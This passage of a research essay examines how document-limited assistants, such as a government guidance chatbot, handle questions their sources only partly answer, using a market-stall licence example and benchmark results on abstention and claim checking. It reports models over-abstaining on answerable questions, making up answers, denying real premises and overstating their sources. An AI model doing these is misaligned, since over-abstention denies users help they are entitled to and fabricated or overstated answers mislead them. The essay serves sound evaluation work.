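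What readers should do next depends on why the information is missing. If the search found nothing, another search of the same website might succeed. If the guidance doesn't cover the point, the reader should look elsewhere. If there is no set time, the reader can stop looking. An assistant that sees only a few passages can usually be sure only that its search found nothing. But if it always says "I could not find", some people will go back to search a website that never had the answer. A publisher could make this less common by giving the assistant a list of known gaps, for example that councils set their own processing times and the national website doesn't collect them.

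Groenendijk and Stokhof's account of indirect answers gives a useful test for the pointer. Some replies connect the question to another that may be easier to get answered, without narrowing down the answer itself. If someone wants to know who did something and learns that it was the treasurer, the remaining question is who the treasurer is. Many people could answer that without knowing who did it. The reply would be useless if only people who could already answer the old question could answer the new one.

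"Your council's street trading page may give its processing time" passes this test because most traders know their council and can find its website. "Contact whoever handles processing times" fails because finding that person is about as hard as finding the processing time. A link to *Food business registration* is worse, because it supports the half of the answer the trader already has and can make "28 days" look like the processing time.

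A good reply might be: "You need to register your food business with your local council at least 28 days before you start trading. The council cannot refuse the registration. You also need a market stall licence, but in the pages I searched I could not find how long councils take to decide on one. Your council's street trading page may give its processing time."

A bad partial answer might contain only true sentences: "Register your food business with your local council at least 28 days before you start trading. You also need a market stall licence. This information may be incomplete. See *Food business registration*."

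### Rules that apply in only part of the country

Even the good version, which mentions the gap the user asked about, omits that the page's 28-day rule covers only England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A trader in Glasgow would reasonably assume that the rule applies there too.

Chatbots make this mistake with real questions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the first report from a ten-week study by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that where rules differed between the UK's four nations, several leading AI models presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact put the same questions to the models every day. For this report, its staff marked repeated responses to 22 questions by hand, covering subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They assessed factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

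Many of the answers in the test were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. With the four nations, the models failed mostly by leaving information out. A rule that is correct for England can mislead a reader in Scotland if the answer doesn't mention England, because readers apply the maxim of quantity and assume that a reply would include any limit on the rule.

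Full Fact tested general chatbots, so it didn't measure how often a document-limited assistant would do this. But restricting the assistant to official pages wouldn't prevent it, because the official page may cover only one nation, and the software may have separated the rule from the heading that names that nation. A groundedness check could also miss the problem, since the passage does support the rule. The problem is often easy to fix. Starting the reply with "In England, Wales and Northern Ireland" adds six words, and the assistant then doesn't need to ask where the user lives.

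The problem is greater where rules vary more. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an assessment of six leading models on American elections, notes that voting procedures differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. It therefore measures accuracy by whether a response is complete and up to date as well as clear. A short list of exceptions can't cover thousands of counties, so for voting questions an assistant should probably ask for the user's location or send them to the local election office.

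### Length, unread caveats and work for the user

One drawback of partial answers is their length. Under Grice's maxims, a speaker should say neither too much nor too little, and Groenendijk and Stokhof rank an answer lower if it contains more information than the question requires. Gaasterland and colleagues describe an early database system whose explanations of failed searches could become long enough to strain the user's attention, so the system let users set a limit in advance.

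In the stall example, though, the good reply is only 25 words longer than the bad one, and most of the extra words deal with the missing half of the question. Other details are better candidates for cutting, such as the fact that registration is free, which answers neither part of the question. The statement that the council can't refuse registration is worth keeping because it corrects the trader's belief that registration needs approval.

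Shorter replies aren't necessarily more careful either. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested language models on questions about public services. When the models had examples to follow, they wrote less but also became less accurate and concentrated on information that GOV.UK didn't support. This is weak evidence about length itself, because the examples may have caused both changes.

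A more serious objection is that people may not read the caveat. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, partly because they "overlook cues signalling errors" and partly because they trust the system over their own judgement. That finding is about wrong advice rather than honest partial answers, but a reader who overlooks signs of an error could easily overlook a sentence saying that the answer is incomplete.

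Better wording should help. Readers are less likely to miss a limit stated in the main sentence than a disclaimer at the end. The assistant could also begin with the gap ("I could not find how long a licence takes, but you must...") or rule out the likely misreading ("The 28 days are your deadline, not the council's processing time"). But the theory can't predict how many readers will still misunderstand. The risk is greatest when the supported part looks like an answer to the missing part, as when both are a number of days. If an assistant can't word such a reply clearly, it may do better to leave out the figure and link to the registration rule, although a trader who never opens the link could then miss the deadline.

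A pointer also leaves the user to search through web pages, which they may have used the assistant to avoid. A link to the council's website is of little help to someone who has already spent an hour on it. But if the corpus lacks the answer, the assistant can't supply it without guessing. A partial answer still leaves the user with only the missing part to research, instead of the whole question as an abstention would, and a good pointer gives them a place to start.

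The complaint is fair when the documents contain the answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof rank a true complete answer above a partial one, and they count a reply as correct only if the speaker believes no better one is available. By that standard, an assistant that has found the processing time but sends the trader to the council anyway has given a bad answer, even if it sounds honest. If a poor search missed the page, the partial answer may be the best reply then available, but the publisher still needs to fix the search.

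## How systems decide whether the documents support an answer

To write an honest partial answer, an assistant has to work out which parts of the question its documents cover. It can check this at five points, three of them before it writes anything. The table shows all five checks applied to the market-stall question ("How do I register a stall selling home-made food, and how long does approval take?"), although a real system may skip some.

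| Decision | Input | Rule | What the user sees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the request | The question and earlier conversation | Stop unclear or out-of-scope questions | A clarifying question or a note on scope | "Do I need a licence?" passes as clear |
| Retrieval cut-off | The search scores | Stop if the best passages score too low | "I could not find anything on that" | A page on stall licences scores well but gives no processing time |
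| Sufficiency judgement | The question and all the passages | Write only if the passages contain an answer | An abstention, or a partial answer if the system judges each part separately | "28 days" looks like a processing time |
| Writing with citations | The question, the passages and an instruction | Attach a source to every statement | An answer with links | The linked page supports only a weaker statement |
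| Claim check | The draft and the passages | Keep only supported claims | A shorter answer, ideally with the gap named | The check removes a condition but keeps the rule |

### Classifying the request

A system can run the first check before searching because it uses only the question. GOV.UK Chat uses a router for this check. Baidya's PassiveQA, which separates asking from abstaining, averages five signs that a question is unclear: it has four words or fewer, a pronoun with nothing to refer to, a vague quantity, no names, or a comparison with only one side. If the average is above 0.45, the system asks a clarifying question. If each sign counts as 0 or 1, at least three must be present. "Do I need a licence?" has five words and only one of the signs, the lack of a name, so it would score 0.2 and the system would treat it as clear.

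A language model could probably recognise that question as unclear, though this would need an extra call. But no check at this stage can detect a gap in the corpus. The full stall question is clear and within scope, and the problem appears only when the search doesn't find a processing time.

### Why a similar passage may not contain the answer

A web cache reports a miss when it doesn't hold a page. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that semantic search has no equivalent, because it always returns its top passages, even if the answer isn't in the index.

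A system can use cut-offs to decide when to abstain. One of PassiveQA's rules is to abstain if the best passage scores below 0.35 and the passages contain fewer than 30% of the question's main words. "How long does a market stall licence take?" has five main words, and three of them are in the title of the GOV.UK page *Market stall licence*. With 60% of the words covered, the rule can't trigger, however low the passages score.

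A stricter cut-off wouldn't help much, because similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing. The sentence "You need a market stall licence from your council" closely matches both "Who issues market stall licences?" and "How long does a market stall licence take?", but it answers only the first. A cut-off that lets the first question through will probably let the second through too.

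Chen and colleagues measured the problem with SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages. They scored each question by how many of its words appeared in the passage, then compared the scores of answerable and unanswerable questions. When the unanswerable questions were about something unrelated, the answerable question scored higher in 99% of comparisons. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage, this fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. So a cut-off can catch a question on a different subject, but it will usually miss one like the question about the stall licence's processing time.

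A closely related passage that lacks the answer can make a model less likely to abstain. *CLADE* (2026) tested three small models on 856 biomedical questions. Some passages gave only the broader category of the correct answer, such as a group of diseases instead of the specific disease. The models abstained 13.8 percentage points less often with these passages than with passages that mentioned neither the category nor the answer.

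### Judging whether the passages are enough

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a direct test, which counts passages as sufficient if they yield a plausible answer to the question. "Plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Because the test doesn't require the correct answer, a system can apply it to live questions, but an out-of-date page can also count as sufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

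The classifier was Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with this definition and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. A simpler check, which looked for the known correct answer in the passages, agreed on only 81%.

The label has only two values, and passages that cover half a question count as insufficient. An assistant that abstained whenever it saw that label would withhold the registration rule from the stall-holder. It should therefore split the question first and judge each part separately. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) also lists what is missing. For the stall question, the list might contain "time the council takes to decide on a licence", which a partial answer could use almost word for word to say what the documents don't cover.

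Joren and colleagues didn't want systems to abstain on every "insufficient" label either, but for another reason. The leading models they tested still gave correct answers to 35–62% of such questions, through knowledge from training, lucky guesses or mistakes by the classifier. They therefore combined the label with the model's confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model several times whether its answer was correct. For commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. A logistic regression then turned the label and the confidence into one score:

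score = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = *a* + *b* × *S* + *k* × *P*

*S* is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if not, and *P* is the model's confidence. The regression fits *a*, *b* and *k* on questions with known answers, and the assistant abstains if the score is below a chosen threshold. For example, with invented values of *a* = −2, *b* = 1.5 and *k* = 4 and a confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.94 if the passages are sufficient and 0.77 if not. Chow's rule gave a threshold of 0.86 for a user with an open helpline, so the assistant would answer that user only if the passages were sufficient.

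Adding the label raised selective accuracy by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on one dataset when the model answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma 27B on a harder dataset, it made no difference.

The formula is flawed for a document-limited assistant because it can allow answers from memory. In this example, insufficient passages and a confidence of 1 give a score of 0.88, so the assistant would answer. Joren and colleagues were counting correct answers from any source. A document-limited assistant should first require sufficient passages, then apply the confidence threshold only to questions that meet that requirement.

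Later methods replace the single label with several signals. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) check a proposed answer against all the passages together and label it supported, refuted or insufficient. They argue that scoring passages one at a time is unreliable. If the system takes the highest score, one passage containing "28 days" may be enough to approve the answer "Approval takes 28 days". If it takes the average, several irrelevant passages can hide one that clearly contradicts the answer. *SURE-RAG* instead passes the individual scores to a second classifier, together with measures of how much the passages cover and whether they disagree.

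The judge scored 0.91 out of 1 on a test made by removing or altering evidence, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o. On a separate test of detecting hallucinations, it scored 0.33 and GPT-4o scored 0.74. A publisher should therefore be wary of results from tests with artificial gaps in the evidence and test any such judge on questions from the publisher's own users.

RINSE, Chen and colleagues' method, doesn't need a draft answer. It adds up three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages together as sufficient. The stall question shows why one score isn't enough, since "28 days" would score well on the second. Across six datasets, RINSE ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-6 Luna using Joren and colleagues'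 prompt. Part of this gap arose because Luna's yes-or-no labels often tied, and each tie counted as half a correct ranking.

RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run on every question. Placed in front of 12 small open models, it cut the share of insufficient cases they answered from 64% to 51%, but it also cut the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86% to 78%. That is a fairly good trade-off if half of all questions lack support, but if only one in ten does, the check loses between five and six supported answers for each unsupported one it prevents.

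### Choosing between answering, asking and abstaining

PassiveQA combines several of these signals to choose one action. Its rule-based version asks the user a question if the passages seem to conflict, abstains if the search results are poor, and asks the user to clarify if the question is unclear. If none of these applies, a model judges whether the passages are sufficient. The conflict rule is doubtful because it treats dissimilar passages as contradictory. It would miss the conflict between two pages that are identical except that one says 14 days and the other 28. A page on food registration and another on stall licences, however, might trigger a needless question.

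PassiveQA gives different messages for an absent topic and for a missing detail that the user couldn't supply. For "Which market gets the most customers?", the reply might be "I found nothing about how busy markets are." For a question about the processing time of a stall licence, it might be "I found pages on market stall licences, but no processing times." A trader who reads the second reply knows the pages are still useful for other questions about the licence. But PassiveQA chooses one action per question, so it can't answer half of the stall question and abstain on the other half unless something splits it first.

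On 900 test questions, the rules raised the share of correct actions only from 34% to 38%, but they cut the hallucination rate from 43% to 34%. Better search without the rules raised the hallucination rate to 52%, which Baidya attributes to more plausible-looking passages. Baidya then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to choose the action. It recognised 58% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 13% for the rules. The two were tested on different test sets, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of training. In the abstract, Baidya credits the trained model with the lower hallucination rate, but in the paper's results the rules achieved it.

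The trained model could still classify a question as answerable when it had information about the topic but not the answer. For "What is the GDP of Iceland?", it had facts about Iceland's location and nickname and classified the question as answerable, so the system made up a figure.

### Writing with citations

If the passages pass these checks, the model writes an answer and attaches a source to each statement. Attaching a source doesn't prove that it supports the statement. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) found that in 6 of 59 confirmed errors, the model cited a place in a guideline for content that wasn't there. That model wrote its answers from memory, so the share may be lower when a model is given the passages.

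Even then, an answer can be wrong in a subtler way, by overstating its source. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference material that covered all or only some parts of a three-part question. When instructed to stay within the material, the models rarely added new facts but sometimes made its claims stronger. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5", referring to an English test score, became "the score needed is 6.5". A reader who followed a link and saw 6.5 on the page would probably take the answer as confirmed.

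### Checking the draft claim by claim

The last check splits the draft into single claims and compares each with the passages. Here it is for the misleading full answer to the stall question:

| Claim in the draft | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Register the food business at least 28 days before trading | Supported | Keep |
| Apply to the council for a market stall licence | Supported | Keep |
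| Approval takes 28 days | Unsupported: the 28 days are the trader's deadline | Remove and name the gap |

If the system only removes the third claim, it leaves two true sentences and no sign that anything is missing. It also has to identify which part of the question the claim addressed, then add "I could not find how long councils take to decide on a licence."

The split must preserve each claim's meaning. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) keeps negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict. "It takes 28 days" has this problem because it might look supported until someone specifies what "it" refers to.

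Deleting unsupported claims from a draft answer often removes supported claims too. One draft in Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting kept "She could face 15 years in prison." Across 916 answers, deletion kept 64% of the text and rewriting kept 80%. But three judge models all flagged unsupported content in more of the rewritten answers than the answers repaired by deletion. Their estimates of how many rewritten answers had unsupported content ranged from 65% to 98%, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the exact percentages.

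The checker makes mistakes too. The one used by Mulakkayala and colleagues caught 86% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported, but 60% of the claims it flagged were supported. In the cardiology study, only about half of the flagged claims were real errors. Rewriting had introduced 35% of the real errors that the checker still flagged at the end.

Masimov and colleagues report real errors in 1.7% of final answers, but they counted only claims that the checker still flagged. From a doctor's blind review, they estimate that 3.2% of the claims the checker accepted were also wrong. That is roughly one wrong claim for every four answers, although the estimate is based on only five errors.

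A publisher can demand more certainty, but the replies then lose most of their content. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used questions with checked answers to set how strict a claim filter must be to reach a reliability target. At a target of 95%, every remaining claim was supported in 96–97% of replies, counting empty replies as fully supported. But only 4–31% of the original claims survived, and roughly half to nine-tenths of the replies ended up empty. The filter scored claims by similarity to the documents, which is a poor guide to support, so it probably discarded many good claims.

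### When deletion removes a condition

Deletion can also make a true statement false. Suppose the draft begins "In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, register at least 28 days before trading." If the software has separated the rule from the heading that names those nations, the checker finds no support for the list. It may then delete the list and leave a rule that is false for Scotland.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives a more dangerous example, an error deliberately planted in medical advice. The edited answer still endorses a diabetes drug but omits the original's rules for days when the patient is ill. A patient who keeps taking the drug through a vomiting illness could develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

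*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in mathematics, where filtering claims one by one can remove a step that later steps need. Its method records which claims depend on which and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the steps that support it. An assistant could likewise record that the 28-day rule depends on its list of nations, so that filtering can't keep the rule without the list. These dependencies may be harder to identify in guidance than in a mathematical solution, though.

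Asking another model to review the shortened answer is unlikely to be enough. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted single errors in clinical notes. Model judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, where 50% is chance. Listing the required facts first and checking each one worked better, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions.

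An assistant could make such a list from the conditions in its passages before it checks the draft. This can't recover a heading that is already missing from a passage, so the software should keep headings attached to their passages when it splits the pages.

### Instructions, training and separate checkers

A publisher can try to get the right behaviour by instructing the model, training it or adding a separate check.

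| Approach | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Almost nothing | Easy to reword, but no reliable way to set how cautious the model is |
| Training | About 20 GPU-hours for one small model, plus suitable examples | Built into one model, with retraining needed to change it |
| Separate checker | From about $0.05 to $9 per 1,000 claims, plus a delay | Works with any model, often with an adjustable threshold |

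A single instruction can greatly reduce unsupported claims. The two models Mohammadi tested made such claims about 71% and 90% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding one sentence that told them to use only the material and point out anything missing cut these figures to 0% and 6%, though the smaller model then withheld 7% of the parts it could have answered. The test had only 30 cases, with short, tidy material. In Chen and colleagues' tests, models told to abstain still answered at least 40% of the cases where the material was insufficient. According to Mohammadi, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that such instructions work well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading.

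Training can make abstention more useful. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a three-billion-parameter model to decline, then name the missing information or ask for it. *GRACE* (2026) rewards a model for citing evidence or refusing, but requires the key evidence to be marked for every training question. Joren and colleagues had mixed results from training models on "I don't know" examples. Their models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

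Chen and colleagues object that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to recognise what it knows, regardless of what its passages contain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) illustrates the concern, because it rewards abstaining less as the model's estimated chance of being right grows. A document-limited assistant would break its rules by answering from memory, even if the answer were correct. A publisher that rents a commercial model may also be unable to train it this way, and if it could, it would have to repeat the training each time the model changed.

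A separate checker avoids these problems, but a cheap one lets more errors through. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Do Rosario and Atef, who work at a chatbot company, compared a small commercial checker with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. The two had nearly the same overall accuracy, but the small checker approved 23% of unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra approved 14%. At five claims per reply, checking 1,000 replies would cost about 24 cents with the small checker and about $45 with GPT-6 Astra.

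Sending GPT-6 Astra only the claims that the small checker was unsure about cost about a third as much as sending every claim, but choosing claims at random worked about as well. Choosing them by content might work better. Wrong numbers made up 42% of the confirmed errors in the cardiology study, so a publisher could sensibly start with claims about deadlines and amounts, such as "Approval takes 28 days."

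## Tests of models on questions the documents do not answer

The less often a model declines when it should, the more errors these checks have to catch. Researchers measure how often it declines by asking it questions whose answers they have deliberately left out of the passages, so they know the model should decline.

The simplest method is to delete the supporting passage and leave related ones in its place. Researchers can also dilute good passages with irrelevant ones, or edit a passage so that it supports a false answer. They then sort the replies:

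| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Passages contain the answer | Correct or wrong answer | Over-abstention |
| Passages lack the answer | Unsupported answer | Correct abstention |

A test needs both rows, because a model that declined everything would have a perfect record on the second.

### When a passage is false

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* compares these methods on the same questions. It tested three small open models on 1,000 questions, with five passages for each. All five passages contained the answer in the supportive condition, three did in the degraded condition, and none did in the missing condition. In the misleading condition, four passages were irrelevant and the fifth supported a wrong answer. For example, when the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the edited passage replaced the singer Tami Lynn's name with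 Anne Archer's and kept the rest of Lynn's biography. Only 532 of the questions allowed a clean swap.

The test compared five policies:

| Policy | Questions answered, supportive passages | Questions answered, misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Also abstain if they lack enough information | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| Reason about that step by step first | 78.5% | 37.8% |
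| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's memory | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Abstain if a second model finds that a passage contradicts the first model's memory | 54.7% | 14.0% |

When the supporting passages were missing, the models almost always followed the instruction to abstain, answering at most 1% of the questions. When they were given a misleading passage, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the name planted in it and only 3% were correct.

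The instruction fails because it makes the model check whether the passages contain enough information to answer, and the edited passage does. Reasoning step by step about whether the information is sufficient usually leads to the same conclusion. The other four passages don't mention the answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicts the false answer in the edited passage.

The instruction also removes some correct answers when the passages are good. In the supportive condition it removed 378 answers, of which about 205 (54%) were wrong and 173 were correct. This is a net benefit even if a wrong answer does only as much harm as a correct one does good.

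The policy of comparing the answer with the model's memory lost many more correct answers, abstaining on half of the questions that the same model had answered correctly under the plain instruction. It would also work badly for government guidance. If a rule changed after the model's training, the model's memory would still contain the old rule, and the check could reject a correct answer taken from the updated page.

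Few people will plant false passages on a government website, but an out-of-date page can likewise lead a model to answer despite an instruction to abstain.

### Searching, then searching again

Larger models also struggle when a fact is missing from the documents. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding new items. The models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version contained the answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 were about things the wiki documented only later.

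One question was how many armour points "copper horse armor" gives. The old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points, when the right number is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of reply a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no way of knowing that the item didn't exist. A government assistant could make the same mistake by telling someone that a newly announced benefit doesn't exist.

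On average, the models acknowledged the gap on only 17% of the unanswerable questions without a search and on 56% with five retrieved passages. Letting them search up to two more times lowered this to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, first declined to answer a question about an unfamiliar creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

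*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Giving the models the option to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. Without it, the average drop is about 2.5 percentage points.

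The two studies probably disagree about the first search because their questions differ. One of the unanswerable questions in the over-searching study is "How many eggs do tigers lay?" A model can detect the false premise without any documents, so searching mostly adds distractions. The question about horse armour is sensible, and a model needs the passages to find that the answer is missing. Gaps in official guidance are usually more like the horse armour question.

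Both studies found that searching more makes models abstain less. In the over-searching study, o4-mini's accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, but its correct abstentions kept falling as the search limit rose to 19. A second search may find a page that the first one missed, but it may also find text that only looks like an answer.

How often models abstain depends heavily on what the search returns. Six models abstained only 16–20% of the time when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer to an unanswerable question, but 89–99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents the search found indicated that there was no answer, because few web pages discuss what is unknown.

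Adding ten such documents to the corpus for each question raised correct abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search ranked the new documents too low. Telling the models that they could abstain raised it to 60.2%, and giving them examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Each prompt change lowered accuracy by less than two points. A publisher with a list of known gaps may therefore do better to put it in the assistant's instructions than on a new page of its website.

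Background detail in a question can also make abstention harder. Thakur and colleagues began each question with a short story about a player. Removing the story raised correct abstention in all ten models tested, presumably because the search no longer returned passages about the story. People who ask about benefits or visas often describe their circumstances too, but an assistant can't simply drop those details because the answer may depend on them.

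### Over-abstention by model

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 15 models from 2025 or earlier. It used invented companies and products, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Each model had 54 questions that its passages answered and 60 that they didn't, in both Japanese and English. The table converts the published rates for five of the models into counts for both languages combined.

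| Model | Correct abstentions (of 120) | Over-abstentions (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 115 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 101 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 23 |

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained five more times than GPT-5, but it also over-abstained 21 more times. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both measures, so a model that declines many questions isn't necessarily declining the right ones. These numbers are small, though, and the wording of the questions may have affected them, since 20 of Claude's 28 over-abstentions were in English even though the English questions were translations of the Japanese ones.

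Nearly all the models had trouble when a long table was split across several passages in shuffled order, often abstaining even though the passages contained the answer. Repeating the column headings in every passage didn't solve the problem. An assistant could have the same difficulty with a long table of fees or benefit rates.

As with sufficiency checks, extra caution is more useful when the documents leave more questions unanswered. In the Minecraft test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more cautious with its reasoning step turned off, correctly abstaining on 88% of the unanswerable questions but attempting only 79% of the answerable ones. With reasoning on, it abstained on 74% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 96% of the answerable ones.

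If 100 of 1,000 questions have no answer in the documents, the cautious setting would give about 116 fewer right answers and 54 fewer wrong ones, based on these results. If abstaining counts as 0, the cautious setting is better only if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. If 300 questions had no answer, that threshold would fall to about 1.2 times. Test designers choose the share of unanswerable questions (30% for the Minecraft questions and half in the over-searching study), so a publisher has to estimate it from its own users' questions.

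Search failures cause some over-abstention. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for research groups, tested two Qwen models with a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts. The models declined 75% and 50% of the questions with the abstracts, compared with 23% and 4% without them. If the relevant document wasn't among the five, the models declined to answer because it was missing. *MuninAI* treats this as a loss because the models could have answered some of the questions from memory, but a document-limited assistant isn't allowed to do that.

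In the Minecraft results, the search retrieved the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, but most models attempted more than 95% of them. These models must have answered some questions without that passage, either from other passages or from memory.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, so researchers can check whether a model detected that information was missing. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to questions that lack a necessary fact. Many are mathematical problems, and others come from history, science and medicine.

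In 45% of cases, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recognised in its reasoning that a fact was missing, but it abstained in only 19% of all cases. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised this in 53% of cases and abstained in 21%. Both models therefore answered in about six out of ten of the cases where they had recognised the gap, often by assuming a value for the missing fact.

Prompting the models to check for missing information before answering raised abstention to 53% and 66%, and they still answered about 99% of the complete questions. Training them to label a question answerable or unanswerable before solving it raised abstention to 88% and 72%, but they then declined 5–8% of the complete questions. After this training, the models abstained more than 99% of the time when they identified a gap, but Qwen3 still missed the gap in about a quarter of the incomplete questions.

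These models had no retrieved passages, so the rates may not apply to a document-limited assistant. But a developer could copy any gap identified in the model's reasoning into a partial answer, as with S2G-RAG's lists of missing information.

AbstentionBench covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, including those with false premises or with answers that have changed since a model's training. Gu and colleagues report that it found intensive training in reasoning can make models worse at abstaining. The Minecraft test's results partly support this. Without a search, turning reasoning on significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and significantly increased it in none. With a search, the effect varied. Correct abstention rose from 35% to 63% for Qwen3 8B but fell from 83% to 65% for Gemma 4 31B. A publisher would have to test its own model with its own search to know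 which setting is safer.

### The newest models

Among the 27 models in the Minecraft test, larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested some of the leading models of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on 194 multiple-choice questions they wrote from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had an option to abstain, and a second version of each question replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. The models answered from memory, without documents.

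When the correct option was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of the questions, Fable 5.1 on 36% and Astra on 63%. Wilcox and colleagues call these false abstentions, but a model that doesn't know the answer should abstain even if the answer is listed. Their published totals imply that when the models answered these questions, Astra was right about 92% of the time, Fable 5.1 about 70% and 5.6 Sol about 58%. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer −4 and an abstention 0, Astra scores about 22 points per 100 questions and 5.6 Sol about −112.

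Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, though every model should then have abstained. Astra answered 37% of the questions when the correct option was present and still answered 26% when every option was wrong. It seems to have chosen a wrong option for most of the questions it had answered before. This tendency may be weaker with open questions, because the model isn't given a list of wrong answers to choose from.

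### Questions from GOV.UK

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on the subject matter of GOV.UK Chat. The dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question-answer pairs. A language model wrote them from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. The researchers tested seven of the models on 7,355 questions and the other four, all ChatGPT models, on 500.

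Without example answers in the prompt, the models abstained on between 0% and 1.37% of the questions. The software that detects abstentions wrongly flags about 0.67% of ordinary answers, so only the highest rate, Kimi-K2's, is clearly more than detection error. The models' replies also averaged more claims than the reference answers, from about 5 more for Gemini 3 Flash to about 17 more for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

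The Open Data Institute, which led the work, concludes that AI "is not brave enough" to say that it doesn't know. The low abstention rates are weak evidence for this. Every question had an answer on GOV.UK, so a model that knew them all should never have abstained. The variation in the quality of the replies is better evidence. Average agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1, with a wide spread around each average, so the models answered some questions that they should have declined or qualified. But a claim counted as supported only if the short reference answer backed it, so some "unsupported" claims may have been true.

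The models also answered from memory, without searching GOV.UK, so the results show what people might get from a general chatbot and can't be used to predict how often a document-limited assistant would abstain. The dataset probably has few questions like the one about the market stall, because the researchers adjusted their prompts so that the reference answers wouldn't send people to other authorities unnecessarily. That makes the answers easier to score, but the right answer about a stall licence is to send the trader to the council.

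The Open Data Institute adds that "no advice is better than bad advice" on such questions. That is an opinion, since nobody in the test acted on a reply. Like the other tests, it can be used to count unsupported answers, but not to measure how many people would believe one, notice the mistake or find a better source after an abstention.

### How the tests score partial answers

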